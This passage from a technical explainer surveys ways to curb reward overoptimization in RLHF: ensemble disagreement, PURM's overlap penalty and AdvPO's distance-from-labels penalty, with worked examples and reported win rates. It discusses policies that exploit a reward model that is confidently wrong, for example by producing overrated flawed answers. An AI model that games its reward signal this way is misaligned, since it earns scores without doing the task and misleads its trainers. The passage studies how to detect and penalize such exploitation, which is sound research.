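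The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule trains the best policy. It does show that the penalty's effectiveness depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. If all five models give a flawed response 5 points, every rule gives it 5 points. This can easily happen, because all the models learn from the same labels. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments where models in an ensemble failed in the same ways, and where taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than averaging.

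Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gets an uncertainty estimate from a single model, PURM. For each response, PURM predicts a bell curve of possible rewards, with a mean and a standard deviation. It learns both from ordinary preference labels. During reinforcement learning, PURM measures how much a response's curve overlaps with those of recently sampled responses, and subtracts a multiple of the average overlap from the reward. The reasoning is that PURM can't clearly distinguish responses whose curves overlap heavily.

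For two curves with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 if their means are equal, 0.88 if the means differ by 1, and 0.32 if they differ by 3. This is a strange way to look for exploits, because a flawed response that scores three points above the rest overlaps little with them and gets a small penalty, while an ordinary response in the middle of the group gets a large one. The penalty on the exploit grows only once the policy produces many responses with similarly inflated scores.

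Still, PURM was right on 84.2% of the comparisons in RewardBench, against 82.9% for a standard reward model and 84.8% for an average of five such models. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with a standard reward model peaked around step 600, while the one trained with PURM improved for longer and reached a higher win rate.

Sun and colleagues also reversed some of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose as the reversed share approached half, then fell as the share grew further. A measure of inconsistent labeling should behave this way, because labels that are nearly all reversed are consistent with each other. This also means PURM's uncertainty can be very low when the preference it has learned is backward.

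### Penalizing distance from the labels

Neither an ensemble nor PURM calculates how far a response is from the labeled ones. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do. They take the vector $e$ that the reward model computes just before its scoring layer, and define the uncertainty of a response as

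$$U=b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{labeled responses}} e_i\,e_i^\top$$

where $b$ sets the scale. This is nearly the score that covariance selection uses to choose labels, and the bound for linear rewards contains a similar term. Here it acts on the policy, which earns less reward for responses in directions that the labeled responses barely cover.

Subtracting the uncertainty from each score makes training depend on label coverage. Suppose stories have their own direction in embedding space, and $b=3$ and $\lambda=1$. A story of length one has an uncertainty of 3 with no labeled stories, 1.5 with three, and 0.3 with 99. Say the story scores two points more than a plain reply, whose uncertainty is 0.3. The policy does better with the plain reply until three stories are labeled, when it does better with the story, unless those labels have also lowered the story's score.

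Diverse labels used in this way enlarge the area where the policy can earn nearly full reward, and they don't need to predict where it will go. This helps if the reward model has become accurate in that area, but if the model's error remains after the new labels are added, the policy is no longer protected against that error.

The matrix $M$ can also overstate how much the labels reveal, because it adds up single responses while annotators judge the differences between them. For example, if annotators make 100 comparisons, each between two equally formal replies, $M$ counts 200 formal replies, and the uncertainty about formality falls from $b$ to $0.07b$. But none of these comparisons shows whether people like formality. A matrix built from the differences would leave the uncertainty at $b$.

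To test the measure, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model and recorded samples throughout reinforcement learning. The uncertainty rose with the gap between the learned and gold rewards. An ensemble of three smaller reward models tracked the gap less well, particularly on Reddit summaries, and using five didn't fix this. Some of the correlation is unsurprising, since almost any measure of drift would rise during training. A harder test would compare responses from the same training step.

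Subtracting $U$ from each response's reward is the simplest way to use it. Their main method, AdvPO, looks at averages instead. It compares the policy's average vector with the average for a set of acceptable reference responses, such as good answers written by people, and charges a total penalty of

$$b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$$

where $g$ is the difference between the two averages. If half of the policy's responses move one unit in some direction and the other half move one unit the opposite way, $g$ doesn't change and neither does the penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. The drawback is that two different exploits could cancel out in the average and escape the penalty.

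They then trained policies with human preference data and had GPT-4 and human labelers compare the responses. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the first method won and lost. The per-response penalty is the one that subtracts $U$.

| Comparison | Dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty against no penalty | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| Per-response penalty against ensemble penalty | 39.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 26 |
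| AdvPO against no penalty | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO against no penalty, both with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

The distance penalty helped in every comparison, but much of AdvPO's success on summaries came from its reference responses, which were good for that task.

For each task, all these policies used the same preference data, so the experiment can't show whether a more diverse set of labels would make the penalty work better. Zhang and colleagues mention, as future work, using the uncertainty to choose new data. Of the penalties covered here, theirs is the only one that measures distance from labeled responses. InfoRM's penalty measures distance from the reference policy's responses, and KL and chi-squared penalties compare probabilities.

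### When the reward model is confidently wrong

OCRM, R2M and SAVE assume that the old labels, or the reward model trained on them, already contain enough information to score the policy's new responses. The penalties make the weaker assumption that the reward model's mistakes come with some measurable sign of uncertainty.

| Method | Source of the correction | Distance from labels? | Main extra cost |
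|---|---|---|---|
| OCRM | Old labels, reweighted | No | 19% more training time |
| R2M | Own rankings and policy's hidden states | No | Small layers to update at every step |
| SAVE | Own scores relative to a learned anchor | No | 12% more time, 24% more memory |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among reward models | No | Several reward models |
| PURM | Overlap with recent responses' rewards | No | A second output and a stored list |
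| AdvPO | Position relative to labeled responses | Yes | A matrix calculation for each response |

Both assumptions can fail when the reward model is confidently wrong. In the earlier three-type example at $\beta=0.5$, overrated flawed answers make up 99% of the optimized policy's output. If the old labels include no flawed answers, OCRM has none to reweight. R2M and SAVE would probably treat the flawed answers as the good ones. An ensemble would not penalize them if all its members had learned the same mistake. PURM would penalize the flawed answers very little at first because their scores are far above the rest.

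A penalty based on distance from the labels could work here if flawed answers are far from the labels in the reward model's embedding, but it must also be large. Subtracting 2 points from the flawed answers alone still leaves them at 65% of the output, while subtracting 5 reduces them to about 0.5%. Because the penalty depends only on distance, it also lowers the reward of better answers that are equally far from the labels. If those answers lose 5 points too, the policy gives ordinary answers 99% of the time, and its true reward ends up slightly below the reference policy's.

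The refund reply with the wrong deadline is harder still, because it may get almost the same penalty as a correct labeled reply, however large $b$ is. A team that sends annotators only the responses with the highest uncertainty would miss this reply too. The team would also need to check some high-scoring responses with low estimated uncertainty.
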